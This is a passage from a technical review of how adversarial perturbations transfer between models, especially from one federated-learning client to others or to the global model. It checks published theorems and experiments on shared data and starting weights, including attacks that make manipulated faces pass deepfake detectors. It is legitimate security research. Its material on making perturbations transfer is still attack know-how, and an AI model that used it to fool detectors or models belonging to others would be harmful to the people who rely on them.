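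The derivation uses the same g_c for both clients, so it assumes that their data differ only in the class mix. Two hospitals with the same share of each diagnosis but different scanners would have D = 0, and the bound would wrongly imply that their models stay identical. The derivation also ignores that each client trains on a limited sample, a simplification that Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. Two clients can therefore have D = 0 with no examples in common, so D does not measure how many examples they share.

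### The penalty as a stability condition

The factor b is below 1 only if μ is greater than γ. With a smaller penalty, each step can increase the distance created by earlier steps. The table uses η = 0.01, the step size in Xiong and colleagues' experiments, with γ = 10 and 50 local steps. The last column gives a cruder limit that their paper does not use. Each step's loss gradient moves a client by at most ηG, while the penalty pulls it back towards w₀, so the client stays within G/μ of w₀. Two clients can therefore be at most 2G/μ apart, whatever their data.

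| Penalty μ | Factor b | Limit from the theorem | Limit for any data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 11.6 · GD | 1.00 · G |
| 1 | 1.09 | 8.2 · GD | 0.79 · G |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.50 · GD | 0.20 · G |
| 11 | 0.99 | 0.40 · GD | 0.18 · G |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.10 · GD | 0.10 · G |

Raising μ from 1 to 11 cuts the theorem's bound by a factor of about 20. But at μ = 1, the theorem improves on the cruder bound only if D is below about 0.1, meaning the clients' class mixes differ by no more than five percentage points in total. The condition μ > γ determines whether the theorem's recursion contracts, but any positive penalty keeps drift bounded, even if that condition fails.

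The condition is also stricter than it needs to be. Hardt and colleagues show that small enough gradient steps on a strongly convex loss bring two models closer together. When the clients' losses are convex, adding the penalty makes them strongly convex, and the factor becomes 1 − ημ. A penalty of 1 then gives a limit of 0.40 · GD instead of 8.2 · GD. For a non-convex loss, the condition depends on how sharply the loss can curve downwards. Li, Sahu and colleagues call this limit L₋, and their convergence proof for FedProx requires μ > L₋. With small enough steps, the same condition makes the distance between two clients contract. L₋ can be far smaller than γ, which covers curvature in both directions.

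Li, Sahu and colleagues point out that even μ > L₋ is sufficient but not necessary for convergence. They tried μ values of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 on five datasets. The best value was 1 on three datasets, 0.01 on another and 0.001 on the last. A large penalty can slow training by holding clients close to their starting point, so an operator has little reason to choose μ = 11 unless it improves the model.

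### Corrections to the theorem

As printed, the theorem sums the differences p_V(c) − p_A(c) and then takes the absolute value of the total. Each client's class shares sum to 1, so the total is always zero, and the derivation would prove that all clients have identical models. Xiong and colleagues almost certainly meant a sum of absolute differences, as in the definition of D above. Zhao and colleagues use such a sum in their formula, and Xiong and colleagues use one to measure data distance in their experiments.

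The final formula also has a plus sign where the derivation has a product. It reads

loss gap ≤ ιηD + G · (1 + b + … + bᵐ⁻¹)

instead of ιηD multiplied by the second term. With μ = 1 and ι = G = 1, the first term is at most 0.02 and the second is about 815. The clients' data would then make almost no difference to the bound, although the paper's main conclusion is that they matter.

With both corrections the inequality is valid, but a small loss gap guarantees a successful attack only if the loss on the attacker's model is high. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the model gives the correct class a probability of e^(−loss). Among C classes, at least one has a probability of 1/C or more, so the model must be wrong whenever its loss exceeds ln C. The attack is therefore certain to fool the victim if

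loss(w_A, x′) − ι · ‖w_A − w_V‖ > ln C.

This is the margin condition with the loss in place of the score. For ten classes, ln C is 2.3, so an attacker who reaches a loss of 6 can tolerate a weight distance of up to 3.7 if ι = 1. If G, D and μ are also 1, the theorem's limit on the distance is 8.2, which is too large to guarantee success, while the cruder limit of 0.79 is small enough. Two clients never get further apart than 2G/μ, so in this example any penalty μ above 2/3.7 ≈ 0.54 guarantees success, regardless of the number of local steps.

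Real networks are much more sensitive. For the ResNet18 input that Evans and Tanner examined, the output could change by about 564 per unit of weight change. At that sensitivity, the tolerated distance falls from 3.7 to less than 0.01.

Xiong and colleagues conclude that perturbations transfer better between clients with similar data. Their theorem only partly supports this, because a small D limits the loss gap but a large D does not imply a large gap. With μ = 1, ι = G = 1 and no classes in common, the bound is about 16, which still allows a gap of zero. Evidence that attacks fail more often between dissimilar clients therefore has to come from experiments.

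### From another client to the global model

Xiong and colleagues bound the distance between two clients, whereas an attack on the global model crosses the distance between a client and the average. Their paper does not derive a bound for this case, but one follows from the triangle inequality. Let q_k be client k's weight in the average, and let S be the theorem's multiplier of GD, which is 8.2 for μ = 1 in the table. If all clients take the same number of steps, then

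‖w_A − w_global‖ ≤ Σ_k q_k · ‖w_A − w_k‖ ≤ S · G · Σ_k q_k · D(A, k).

The attacker's own term in the average is zero. With ten equal clients that each hold one class, D is 2 for the other nine, so the average is 1.8 and the limit for the global model is 10% lower than the limit for another client. With 100 equal clients and D still at 2 for the others, it is only 1% lower.

The triangle inequality does not account for the partial cancellation of the clients' movements in the average. If ten clients each move a distance r at right angles to one another, any two end up 1.41r apart, but each is only 0.95r from the average. The global model is then a considerably closer target than another client's model.

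An attacker may also use the global model it received at the start of the round. The new global model is an average of clients that each moved at most 0.40 · G from that starting point when μ = 1, so it has moved no further itself. Over R rounds, the drift is at most R times as much. Li, Sahu and colleagues obtain a limit that shrinks as training settles. If each client solves its local problem exactly and the server averages all clients, one round moves the global model by at most

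B / (μ − L₋) · ‖∇f‖

where ∇f is the gradient of the combined training loss. B measures how long the clients' individual gradients are relative to the combined one, and equals 1 when all clients have the same loss. With convex losses, μ = 1, B = 2 and a combined gradient of length 0.1, the global model moves by at most 0.2.

B cannot stay small all the way to convergence if the clients' data differ, because the clients' gradients cancel and the combined gradient approaches zero while each client's own gradient remains sizeable. Li, Sahu and colleagues therefore assume a limit on B only where the combined gradient is above some threshold. Late in training, a client can still move well away from the global model in every round even though the global model hardly changes, so a global model from several rounds ago may be closer to the current one than a freshly trained local model is.

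### The lower bound on gradient alignment

Li, Gao and Wang study the cosine between the input gradients of the surrogate and the target, which is roughly the fraction of the white-box effect that carries over. The surrogate is θ*, the best model that central training on all the data could produce, and the target is a federated model θ′. They consider only models whose input gradient points along the weight vector, as in a linear classifier, so the cosine between the gradients equals the cosine between the weights.

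Their main ingredient is a convergence result for FedAvg from Li, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence of FedAvg on Non-IID Data*. It assumes a smooth, strongly convex loss, gradients of limited size and a step size that shrinks over time. Let T be the total number of local steps per client and E the number between one averaging and the next. The expected excess loss, meaning the amount by which the federated model's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss, is then at most

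Q / (a + T − 1), with Q = κ · [ 2N/s + s·a·r²/2 ].

Here s is the strong-convexity constant, κ is the smoothness constant L divided by s, a is the larger of 8κ and E, and r² is the expected squared distance from θ* near the start of training. The details of the federation enter through

N = noise + 6LΓ + 8(E − 1)²G² + 4E²G²/K.

The noise term comes from training on random examples. K is the number of clients the server averages in each round. Γ measures data heterogeneity as the lowest loss a single shared model can reach minus the average of the lowest losses the clients could reach separately. The number of local steps, E, has a large effect because it is squared in the bound.

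To get from the excess loss to a cosine, Li, Gao and Wang use two inequalities. The first is θ′·θ* ≥ ‖θ*‖², and the second is ‖θ′‖·‖θ*‖ ≤ excess loss. Dividing one by the other and inserting the convergence result gives their theorem:

expected cosine ≥ ‖θ*‖² · (a + T − 1) / Q.

The theorem's lower bound on the expected cosine grows without limit as training continues, but a cosine cannot exceed 1. For example, suppose there are 100 equal clients, with ten taking part in each round and five local steps per round. If Γ is 0.1 and L, s, G, r, the length of θ* and each client's gradient variance are all 1, then N is about 139 and Q about 281. The bound passes 1 after 275 steps and is 3.6 after 1,000.

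The second inequality is the main source of the error. It fails when the federated model reaches the optimum, because the excess loss is then zero but the product of the two lengths is not. The first inequality can also fail, for instance when θ′ is 0.9 times θ*. The loss in the proof is also a problem because it is a sum of squared outputs with no labels, and under the stated assumptions its minimum is at zero weights, where the cosine is undefined.

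Li, Gao and Wang use the theorem to explain why attacks from a centrally trained surrogate transfer less well to a federated target than to a centrally trained one. They represent central training by E = 1 and K = 1, which reduces N and so raises the lower bound. In the example, N falls to 4.6 and the bound after 1,000 steps rises to 76. Even if both bounds were valid, they would not establish which model is easier to attack. A cosine with a lower bound of 0.3 could be 0.9, while one with a lower bound of 0.6 could be 0.7.

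The formula also does not always make the centrally trained model the easier target. A federation that averages ten clients after every step has an N of 1.0, compared with 4.6 for central training, so by the same reasoning the federated model would be the easier target. Averaging more clients per round also lowers N and raises the supposed minimum transfer, but Li, Gao and Wang found in their experiments that it made attacks less successful.

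Another theorem supports the benefit of averaging. If n models train independently on different samples, averaging their outputs divides the variable part of their squared error on perturbed inputs by n and leaves the systematic part unchanged. The systematic part consists of errors that the models tend to share, and a transfer attack depends on those errors. The theorem does not directly apply to FedAvg, which averages weights rather than outputs and whose clients are not independent because they start each round from the same model.

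### What the convergence result implies for alignment

The result of Li, Yang and colleagues does lead to a valid bound, although Li, Gao and Wang do not derive it. Strong convexity makes the excess loss at least (s/2)·‖θ′ − θ*‖². The expected squared distance from the optimum is therefore at most

2Q / ( s · (a + T − 1) ).

In the example, this limit is 0.56 after 1,000 steps. A model at that distance has a cosine of at least 0.66 with θ*, by the earlier formula for how far drift can turn a linear model's gradient. After 10,000 steps, the limit is 0.056 and the cosine is at least 0.97.

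In this setting, heterogeneity and extra local steps delay alignment but do not prevent it. The federated and central models both approach θ* as training converges, so a perturbation computed on θ* eventually has almost its full white-box effect on either model, and any protection from federated training disappears.

That conclusion depends on the shrinking step size. Li, Yang and colleagues also construct a regression problem in which FedAvg with a fixed step size η settles at a distance from the optimum proportional to (E − 1)·η. The gap vanishes with one local step per round (E = 1). With several local steps, each client moves towards its own optimum before the server averages, and the average movement need not point to the shared optimum. Fixed step sizes are the usual practice, according to Li, Sahu and colleagues, so local steps can leave a lasting difference between federated and central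 models. Whether that difference stops a perturbation from transferring depends on the perturbation's margin.

### Local steps, class mix and the shared start

Similar data provide a useful guarantee mainly when local training is short. With μ = 1 and the other values from the FedProx example, five local steps give a limit of 0.06 · GD, compared with 0.10 · G for any data. Taking the class mix into account therefore improves the guarantee when D is below about 1.6. After 50 steps, the table implies that it helps only when D is below about 0.1, because the possible growth at each step outweighs the benefit of similar data.

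The worst-case growth is a poor guide to typical drift, on which Zhao and colleagues provide some direct evidence. They divided each of three datasets, two of images and one of spoken keywords, among ten clients. They varied the class-mix distance between each client and the whole dataset across eight levels, from 0 to 1.8. All runs on a dataset began from the same weights. After one round, the distance between the federated and centrally trained weights increased with the class-mix distance in every layer. This supports the role of D in the theorem, although they did not test whether perturbations transferred.

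Starting all clients from the same weights removes a term that could otherwise dominate the bound. If two clients began a round at a distance d₀ from each other, the recursion would add bᵐ · d₀ to the bound on their final distance. If each client's penalty pulls it towards its own starting weights, this term is 74 · d₀ after 50 steps at μ = 1 and 0.6 · d₀ at μ = 11. Zhao and colleagues make the same point about clients that start from different weights. FedAvg and FedProx reset d₀ to zero whenever the server sends out a new global model, so differences between clients cannot build up from one round to the next. Clients that have left the federation, or that continue training a personalised model from their own earlier weights, do not receive this reset.

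## Controlled comparisons: models trained on overlapping data

A surrogate's training data can resemble the target's in three ways. The two models may be trained on the same examples, such as the same 10,000 photographs. They may be trained on different examples from the same distribution, such as two batches of photographs from one source. Or they may share only the task, as when two hospitals look for the same diseases with different scanners. Models that share examples normally share the distribution and the task as well, so high transfer between them is weak evidence that the examples themselves matter.

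### Early tests on disjoint data

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, into two halves. They trained networks A and B, which had different layer sizes, on the first half, and network C, which had the same layer sizes as A, on the second. For each network, they looked for the smallest perturbations that made it misclassify every test image, then tried these on the other two networks. They also enlarged the perturbations to a standard size of 0.1, a typical change per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

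| Surrogate → target | Training images | Errors, smallest perturbation | Errors, enlarged to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | same half | 26.2% | 98% |
| B → A | same half | 6.25% | 96% |
| A → C | different halves | 5.9% | 43% |
| C → A | different halves | 8.2% | 27% |
| B → C | different halves | 5.1% | 22% |
| C → B | different halves | 8.2% | 50% |
| Random noise | – | 2.2–2.6% | 2.6–2.8% |

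The smallest perturbations have almost no margin, and most of them failed on the other networks. The enlarged ones transferred almost every time between networks trained on the same half. They transferred less often between networks trained on different halves, but caused at least eight times as many errors as noise of the same size. Shared training examples therefore made transfer much more likely but were not required for it. Their effect may be larger than the table suggests, because A and B also differ in their layer sizes. But with only three networks, some of the gap could be due to chance.

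In another of their tests, some perturbations rarely transferred even though all the models had the same training set. The smallest perturbations that fooled a network like A fooled a classifier built on an autoencoder (a network trained to reconstruct its input) on only 2% of images.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, divided MNIST into five disjoint sets of 10,000 images and trained five types of model on each set. More than 94% of perturbations transferred between two logistic regression models, and at least 49% transferred between two neural networks. Support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers were less vulnerable to perturbations made on another model of their own type. Models of the same type shared no training images, so these figures do not measure how much shared images would have increased transfer.

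When Papernot and colleagues compared different types of model, they trained every model on the full set of 50,000 images. The support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the images perturbed on the logistic regression model. The neural network misclassified only 38.27% of the images perturbed on the network itself and a smaller share of those perturbed on any other type, down to 0.82%. The neural network's rates are below the 49% minimum between neural networks with no training images in common, but the perturbations were also limited to 0.25 of the pixel range instead of 0.3, and most of those made on the network failed against the network itself. The two tests therefore do not show whether a similar type of model helps an attack more than identical training data does.

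### Why separate samples produce shared weaknesses

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual explanation for transfer between models that share no training examples. It defines a feature as any pattern in the input that helps to predict the label. Some features, such as a cat's ears, are robust to small perturbations. Others predict the label well on ordinary images, but a small perturbation can reverse them, and people generally cannot see them. Models learn whatever features predict the label, so two models trained on separate samples from the same distribution tend to learn the same fragile ones. A perturbation that reverses those features then causes both models to misclassify the image.

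In "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", Ilyas et al. (2019) perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image until a standard network put it in a chosen wrong class, then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the resulting images look mislabelled. New networks trained only on these images reached 63.3% accuracy on ordinary test images when the wrong classes were chosen at random, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy was still 43.7% when all images from a class received the same wrong label, even though a network relying on visible content would then misclassify ordinary images. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also predict the labels of ordinary images.

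They then trained five architectures on the second kind of dataset, made with a ResNet-50. When the same architectures were trained normally, the ResNet-50's perturbations most often fooled those that had learned most from this dataset. This is what the explanation predicts, but five architectures is a small sample, and the better learners may also resemble a ResNet-50 in other ways.

Nakkiran (2019) argues in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that many perturbations exploit quirks of a single model. Nakkiran searched for perturbations that fooled one CIFAR-10 network while ten others, trained on the same images from different random weights, still classified the image correctly. These perturbations succeeded on the first network 98.6% of the time. On a newly trained network with the same architecture and data, they produced the attacker's chosen label only 0.8% of the time, compared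 with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. Networks trained on images with the new perturbations also learned almost nothing about ordinary images.

Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never attributed all adversarial perturbations to shared features. They added that perturbations that neither transfer nor help train a new network strengthen the evidence that the two properties are linked. The reply is convincing for PGD, but Nakkiran's result rules out the stronger claim that any perturbation that fools one model will fool another trained on the same data. The geometry of high-dimensional linear models also rules out this claim.

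A different objection concerns how the models learn. Li, Wang and colleagues (*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, 2023) compared ordinary supervised training with three methods that learn from unlabelled images: matching altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. They then added a simple classifier to each network so that all performed the same task. Perturbations transferred well between three different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between two ResNet-50 networks when one had learned with labels and the other by matching altered copies.

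The fragile features were also less useful outside supervised training. On CIFAR-10 images that contained only such features, the worst of the four methods kept 31% of the accuracy it reached on normal images. On images with only robust features, every method kept at least 79%. Two models can thus share their examples, architecture and final task but have largely separate weaknesses. This offers little protection in an ordinary federation, because all clients train with the same method.

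In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) propose a mechanism that would explain when models trained on similar data have similar weaknesses. They trained tiny networks to distinguish seven classes with an internal layer of only two units. The directions representing the seven classes cannot all be at right angles in two dimensions, so evidence for one class also shifts the scores of others. An attacker can exploit this interference with small changes to the evidence for several classes at once. Which changes work depends on how the network arranges these directions.

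When the evidence for each class varied independently, networks with different random starting weights learned different arrangements, and only 5% of perturbations transferred. Transfer rose to 33% when the evidence for certain pairs of classes tended to appear together, and to 98% when a pattern of correlations linked all the classes. Within each condition, the networks had the same task and data distribution. A shared distribution therefore produced reliable transfer only when it largely determined the arrangement the networks learned.

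It is uncertain how far this applies to large models, which have many other weaknesses an attacker could exploit. However, Stevinson and colleagues found that image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds arranged their classes similarly in the final layer, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.99. Natural images therefore seem to constrain the arrangement quite strongly.

### Varying the overlap

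In *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) varied the share of training images common to the surrogate and the target from 0% to 100%. Both models had the same architecture and equally large training sets, so reducing the overlap did not reduce the surrogate's training data. Separately, they varied the number of classes the models shared. They measured attack success as the drop in the target's accuracy on test images from the shared classes, and averaged five runs for each setting on the four main datasets.

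| Dataset | Correlation of success with shared images | Correlation of success with shared classes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −0.43 | 0.66 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | −0.31 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 0.82 | 0.22 |

Attacks were more successful when the models shared more training images on three datasets, but less successful on CIFAR-10. Richards and colleagues have no explanation for the reversal. One possibility is that particular images matter more when a model memorises them. CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many images per class as CIFAR-10, and the researchers trained on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet for 200 passes through the data, compared with 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for Fashion-MNIST. The experiment did not separate the effects of these differences from those of other differences between the datasets.

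A correlation also measures how consistent a trend is, not how large. A correlation of 0.81 could describe a rise in success of two percentage points or of forty. Each correlation also combines settings where the models shared all their classes with settings where they shared only a few, so the effect of shared examples is mixed with the effect of a different task.

Results varied most from run to run when the models had few classes in common. This may be partly because, with two shared classes, all the test images come from those two, and the result depends heavily on which two they are. Richards and colleagues then tried an attack that ignored a random selection of the surrogate's classes at each step. With this attack, the number of shared classes made little difference on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, and success rose steadily with the share of common images. This is better evidence that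 shared examples help, at least on those datasets. However, the researchers allowed changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, which is more than nine times the common limit of 8/255 if 1 is the full pixel range. Overlap could matter more or less for smaller perturbations.

### Sixty deepfake detectors

A much larger comparison, *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, concerns classifiers that distinguish real faces from manipulated ones. The researchers trained 60 detectors, one for every combination of three properties:

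- **Backbone**, the main body of the network: three convolutional networks (EfficientNet-B4, ResNet34 and Xception) and three Transformers (Swin-T, DeiT-S and ViT-B/16).
- **Pretraining**, the earlier training on another task: either ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, or face recognition.
- **Training data**: face swaps, faces with altered expressions or movements (reenactment), fully synthetic faces, edited faces, or all four together.

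Each of the 60 detectors served in turn as the surrogate. For each one, two attacks, AutoAttack and CW-EOT, perturbed 2,000 manipulated images so that the surrogate would accept them as authentic, changing no pixel by more than 8/255. The images were then tested on the other 59 detectors, which gave 3,540 source-target pairs per attack. AutoAttack combines several standard methods. CW-EOT searches for a perturbation that still works after small random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and added noise, and it aims to pass the surrogate's threshold by a set margin. Both attacks succeeded on the surrogate more than 99% of the time on average.

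Two detectors trained on the same data may also share a backbone or pretraining, so a simple average would mix the effects of all three. The researchers therefore compared surrogate-target pairs within groups matched on backbone and pretraining. In one group, every surrogate is a ResNet34 pretrained on ImageNet and every target is a Swin-T pretrained on faces. Excluding detectors trained on all four manipulations, this group has four pairs with the same training data and 12 with different data. The difference for the group is the mean success rate of the four pairs minus that of the 12. The effect of shared training data is the average of this difference over 132 such groups.

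| Property shared by surrogate and target | Added success, AutoAttack (95% interval) | Added success, CW-EOT (95% interval) | CW-EOT minus AutoAttack (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 22.34 (18.88 to 25.80) | 13.48 (9.71 to 17.25) | −8.86 (−11.34 to −6.37) |
| Pretraining | 9.39 (7.58 to 11.20) | 21.25 (16.42 to 26.09) | 11.86 (7.03 to 16.70) |
| Training data | 3.19 (1.68 to 4.70) | 19.03 (14.60 to 23.46) | 15.84 (11.92 to 19.76) |
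| Architecture family (different backbones) | 3.73 (1.70 to 5.77) | 7.12 (4.35 to 9.88) | 3.39 (−0.34 to 7.11) |

All figures are percentage points. Each shared property raised transfer under both attacks, and the results remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The effect of each property except architecture family also differed significantly between the two attacks. The main pattern persisted when the researchers left out any one backbone or training set. However, they trained each detector only once, so the intervals do not fully cover the variation between training runs.

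The effect of shared training data was six times as large under CW-EOT as under AutoAttack, so how much data overlap adds depends on the attack. The researchers suggest that AutoAttack exploits details of the backbone, while CW-EOT exploits cues that different networks learn from the same data. This is plausible because a perturbation that has to survive rotation and noise cannot depend on fine details of one network. The researchers did not compare the detectors' gradients or internal representations, which would have tested this explanation more directly.

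The pretraining result also largely concerns shared data. In 750 of the 870 matched groups behind it, the surrogate and the target have different backbones, so they cannot have started from the same weights. They do share the earlier training task and its images, along with some training settings that the researchers chose separately for each kind of pretraining. Weaknesses learned from the earlier data can evidently outlast training on a new task.

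The backbone result is more mixed because its published averages combine two kinds of groups. In 40 of the 90 groups, the surrogate and the target have the same pretraining, so pairs with the same backbone also start from the same pretrained weights. In the other 50, the surrogate and the target have different pretraining.

None of the 132 groups in the training-data comparison contains two detectors with the same backbone and pretraining, because if they also shared training data they would be the same detector. Shared data therefore increased transfer even without shared starting weights. But the comparison omits the typical federated case, in which models share an architecture and starting weights but train on different data.

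### Why the average is low and the best choice is high

Averaged over all 59 possible surrogates, AutoAttack fooled a target on 7.21% of the manipulated images that the target had detected before the attack, and CW-EOT did so on 19.52%. Most of those surrogates match the target poorly. For example, only nine have the same backbone, and AutoAttack depends heavily on a shared backbone.

The researchers also calculated the share of images on which at least one surrogate succeeded. Suppose three surrogates each fool the target on 20 of 100 images, with no overlap. Their average success rate is 20%, but an attacker who could pick the right surrogate for each image would succeed on 60%. With all 59 surrogates and both attacks available, the detectors failed on an average of 96.37% of images, and the most resistant one failed on 63.06%.

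A stricter version excluded every surrogate that had the target's backbone or had trained on all of the target's manipulated images. The mean was then 29.71% for AutoAttack, 62.59% for CW-EOT and 64.48% for the two together. For a target trained on one kind of manipulation, this left 30 surrogates and therefore 60 perturbed versions of each image. Half of the 30 had the same pretraining as the target, which was the most helpful property under CW-EOT, so the surrogates were more similar to the target than the exclusions might suggest.

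An attacker could achieve the 64.48% success rate by learning from the target which version of each image had worked. With one surrogate and no feedback, an attacker's success rate is closer to the averages, though a well-matched surrogate can do considerably better. A low success rate from one surrogate, or from an average of many, is therefore poor evidence that a detector is robust.

### What the "different" training sets share

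All 60 detectors trained on the same real images. Their training sets differed only in the manipulated images, which all came from one collection, FaceForensics++. The researchers also used the same validation set, containing all four kinds of manipulation, to choose which version of each detector to keep and to set its decision threshold. The 19.03 points are therefore the effect of also sharing manipulated images, when every pair already had much of its data in common. Perturbations might transfer less between two detectors with no images in common than they did between the mismatched pairs, in which case the full effect of shared data would be larger.

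The manipulated images also differed in kind. A detector trained on face swaps and one trained on synthetic faces saw different examples from different distributions. They arguably perform somewhat different tasks too, since swapped and generated faces show different signs of manipulation. On average, the detectors trained on one manipulation scored 93.1% at recognising it, but all 60 detectors averaged only 75.3% on the full mixture. The score is the chance that a detector rates a random manipulated image as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing gives 50%. Some mismatched targets may therefore have only narrowly detected unfamiliar manipulations. Those detections would be easy to overturn, which would make the measured benefit of shared data smaller.

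Sharing training examples was not sufficient for high transfer. The combined training set contained every edited face used to train the face-editing detectors, yet CW-EOT transferred between these two groups only 13–14% of the time. It transferred 24–34% of the time between the combined-data detectors and those trained on the other three manipulations. These figures are simple averages, not matched comparisons. Surrogates trained on the combined data were also not clearly better than those trained on a single manipulation. Under CW-EOT, transfer from combined to single was 0.81 points higher than in the reverse direction, but the interval of −14.92 to 16.53 allows for a large advantage either way.

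Training a second set of face-swap detectors on new faces swapped by the same methods would isolate the effect of the specific training examples. If perturbations transferred to these detectors as well as to those trained on the original swaps, the 19.03 points would reflect the data distribution, and an attacker could get the same benefit by collecting similar data. If the perturbations transferred less well, access to the target's own training examples would itself be an advantage. A client has that access to its own share of the federation's data.

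## Controlled comparisons: models that start from the same weights

Clients in a federation train on different data but start each round from the same weights. If the shared start makes perturbations transfer, a client's local model is a good surrogate for the global model even when its data are unlike the other clients' data. But perturbations also transfer between image classifiers that never shared any weights, so it is unclear how much the shared start adds.

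### When a shared start keeps models matched

When McMahan and colleagues averaged the weights of two digit classifiers, the resulting model performed well only if both classifiers had started from the same random weights. A shared start probably keeps each internal unit in the same role in both networks, so averaging does not mix units with different roles.

This gives a test of whether two networks with weights w₁ and w₂ still match. Researchers move in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and measure the error along the way:

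barrier = max over α of error(α·w₁ + (1 − α)·w₂) − mean of the two networks' own errors

where α runs from 0 to 1. A barrier near zero means that the two networks lie in one connected region of low error.

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained two copies of a network from the same random starting weights. Both copies saw the same images, but in different orders and with different random alterations. They then measured the error of networks whose weights were interpolated between the two trained copies. Only for the smallest network, a digit classifier, did the error barely rise. For the larger networks, it rose to the level of guessing, so the same random start was not enough to keep the copies matched.

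The copies did stay connected when Frankle and colleagues trained a single network for a while before splitting it into copies. The split had to come after about 3% of training for ResNet-20 and 1.5% for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, and after 16% to 20% on ImageNet. Giving the CIFAR-10 copies a full training run after the split made no difference, so the result was not due to their having less time to separate.

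Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, copied a network, slightly changed one copy, and trained both on the same batches in the same order. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to send the copies into separate regions, but this sensitivity faded quickly. Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialized ones, although stability varied between tasks and more pretraining sometimes made language models less stable.

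A pretrained start therefore has a different effect from a random one. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) trained pairs of networks on the same new task. Pairs that started from weights pretrained on ImageNet had no barrier between them. Pairs that started from random weights had a clear barrier, even when both networks had the same random weights. The pretrained pairs also ended closer together:

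| New task | Distance between weights, pretrained start | Distance between weights, random start |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 200 | 255 |
| Clip art | 178 | 822 |
| Simple drawings | 219 | 777 |
| Photographs | 193 | 815 |

On chest X-rays, the pretrained and randomly initialized pairs differ by only about a quarter in the distance between their weights, but far more in how similar their features are. On a scale from 0 to 1, feature similarity in an early layer was 0.82 for the pretrained pair and 0.01 for the random pair. In the last block of layers, it was only 0.16 and 0.04. Distance between weights is therefore a poor guide to whether two networks use the same features, and even starting from pretrained weights keeps features similar mainly in the earlier layers.

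After the first rounds, clients in a federation are more like copies of a partly trained network than copies of a random one. ResNet-20 became stable after 2,000 steps. If each round advances the global model by about 60 ordinary steps, that is roughly 33 rounds. This estimate is crude. It may be too low because clients train on different data, not just the same data in different orders, but it could also be too high because clients train only briefly before the server averages their models. High barriers between the clients' models would usually produce a poor average, so a federation that trains well is some evidence that the models remain connected.

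A low error barrier between two models is weaker evidence that perturbations transfer, because the barrier measures errors on ordinary images. Two models can agree on those images while their input gradients point in different directions. None of the three studies (Frankle et al., Kwok et al. and Neyshabur et al.) tested adversarial perturbations.

### Transfer without a shared start

Kurakin and colleagues trained two copies of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, from different random weights and with the images in different orders. They perturbed 1,000 test images by up to 16 brightness levels out of 255 and also tested the perturbed images on two related networks: a version of Inception v3 with a different activation function (the non-linear function in each unit) and Inception v4, a newer design. The table gives the range of results when each of the two copies was used as the surrogate.

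| Attack | Error on the surrogate itself | Transfer to the other copy | Transfer to the changed activation | Transfer to Inception v4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step (FGSM) | 65–66% | 56–58% | 58–59% | 47–51% |
| Several steps | 78–79% | 41–46% | 40–45% | 30–33% |
| Several steps towards the least likely class | 99–100% | 13–15% | 13% | 9–10% |

The transfer rate varied about fourfold with the choice of attack, and the attack that was strongest against the surrogate transferred worst. The activation function had little effect. No two networks had the same starting weights, so substantial transfer does not require a shared start, but we cannot estimate from this experiment how much a shared start would add. The transfer rate also counts ordinary mistakes, which may account for some of the 13–15%.

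At larger budgets, perturbations can transfer almost completely between networks that start from different weights. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* reports a test with ten ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds. A perturbation designed to push images of one class into another worked about as well on new networks as on those used to make it, or slightly less well. The smallest budget was 0.25 per value, about eight times the common limit of 8/255 if the full pixel range is 1.

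BenShmuel (2022), in *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, started two networks from independent random weights and measured the angle between their adversarial perturbations after each training step. The perturbations began to align within the first few steps, before either network's accuracy had improved, and this alignment cannot have come from shared starting weights.

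The training method can also make models more alike. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports that adversarially trained classifiers are sensitive in similar regions of an image, even when their architectures differ. Perturbations transferred better among these classifiers than among ordinary ones or between the two groups. If a federation uses adversarial training, an outsider may get a better surrogate by using it too, even if they never had the federation's weights.

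*TREND* (2020) concludes that initialisation has little effect on transfer. Ten ResNet18 networks with different seeds each produced nearly the same number of transferable images (8,166 on average, with a spread of 104), while the choice of training algorithm made a larger difference. One random start is therefore about as good as another for a surrogate, but these results don't show whether a surrogate would do better with the target's own starting weights.

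### Changing only the starting weights

In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) varied the starting weights while keeping the data, architecture and training algorithm fixed. They trained one surrogate and 100 targets on MNIST, then made 100 perturbations of each of 1,000 images. On average, a perturbation fooled 8% of the targets. In a similar test on CIFAR-10, with 100 images and a larger network, the average was 36%.

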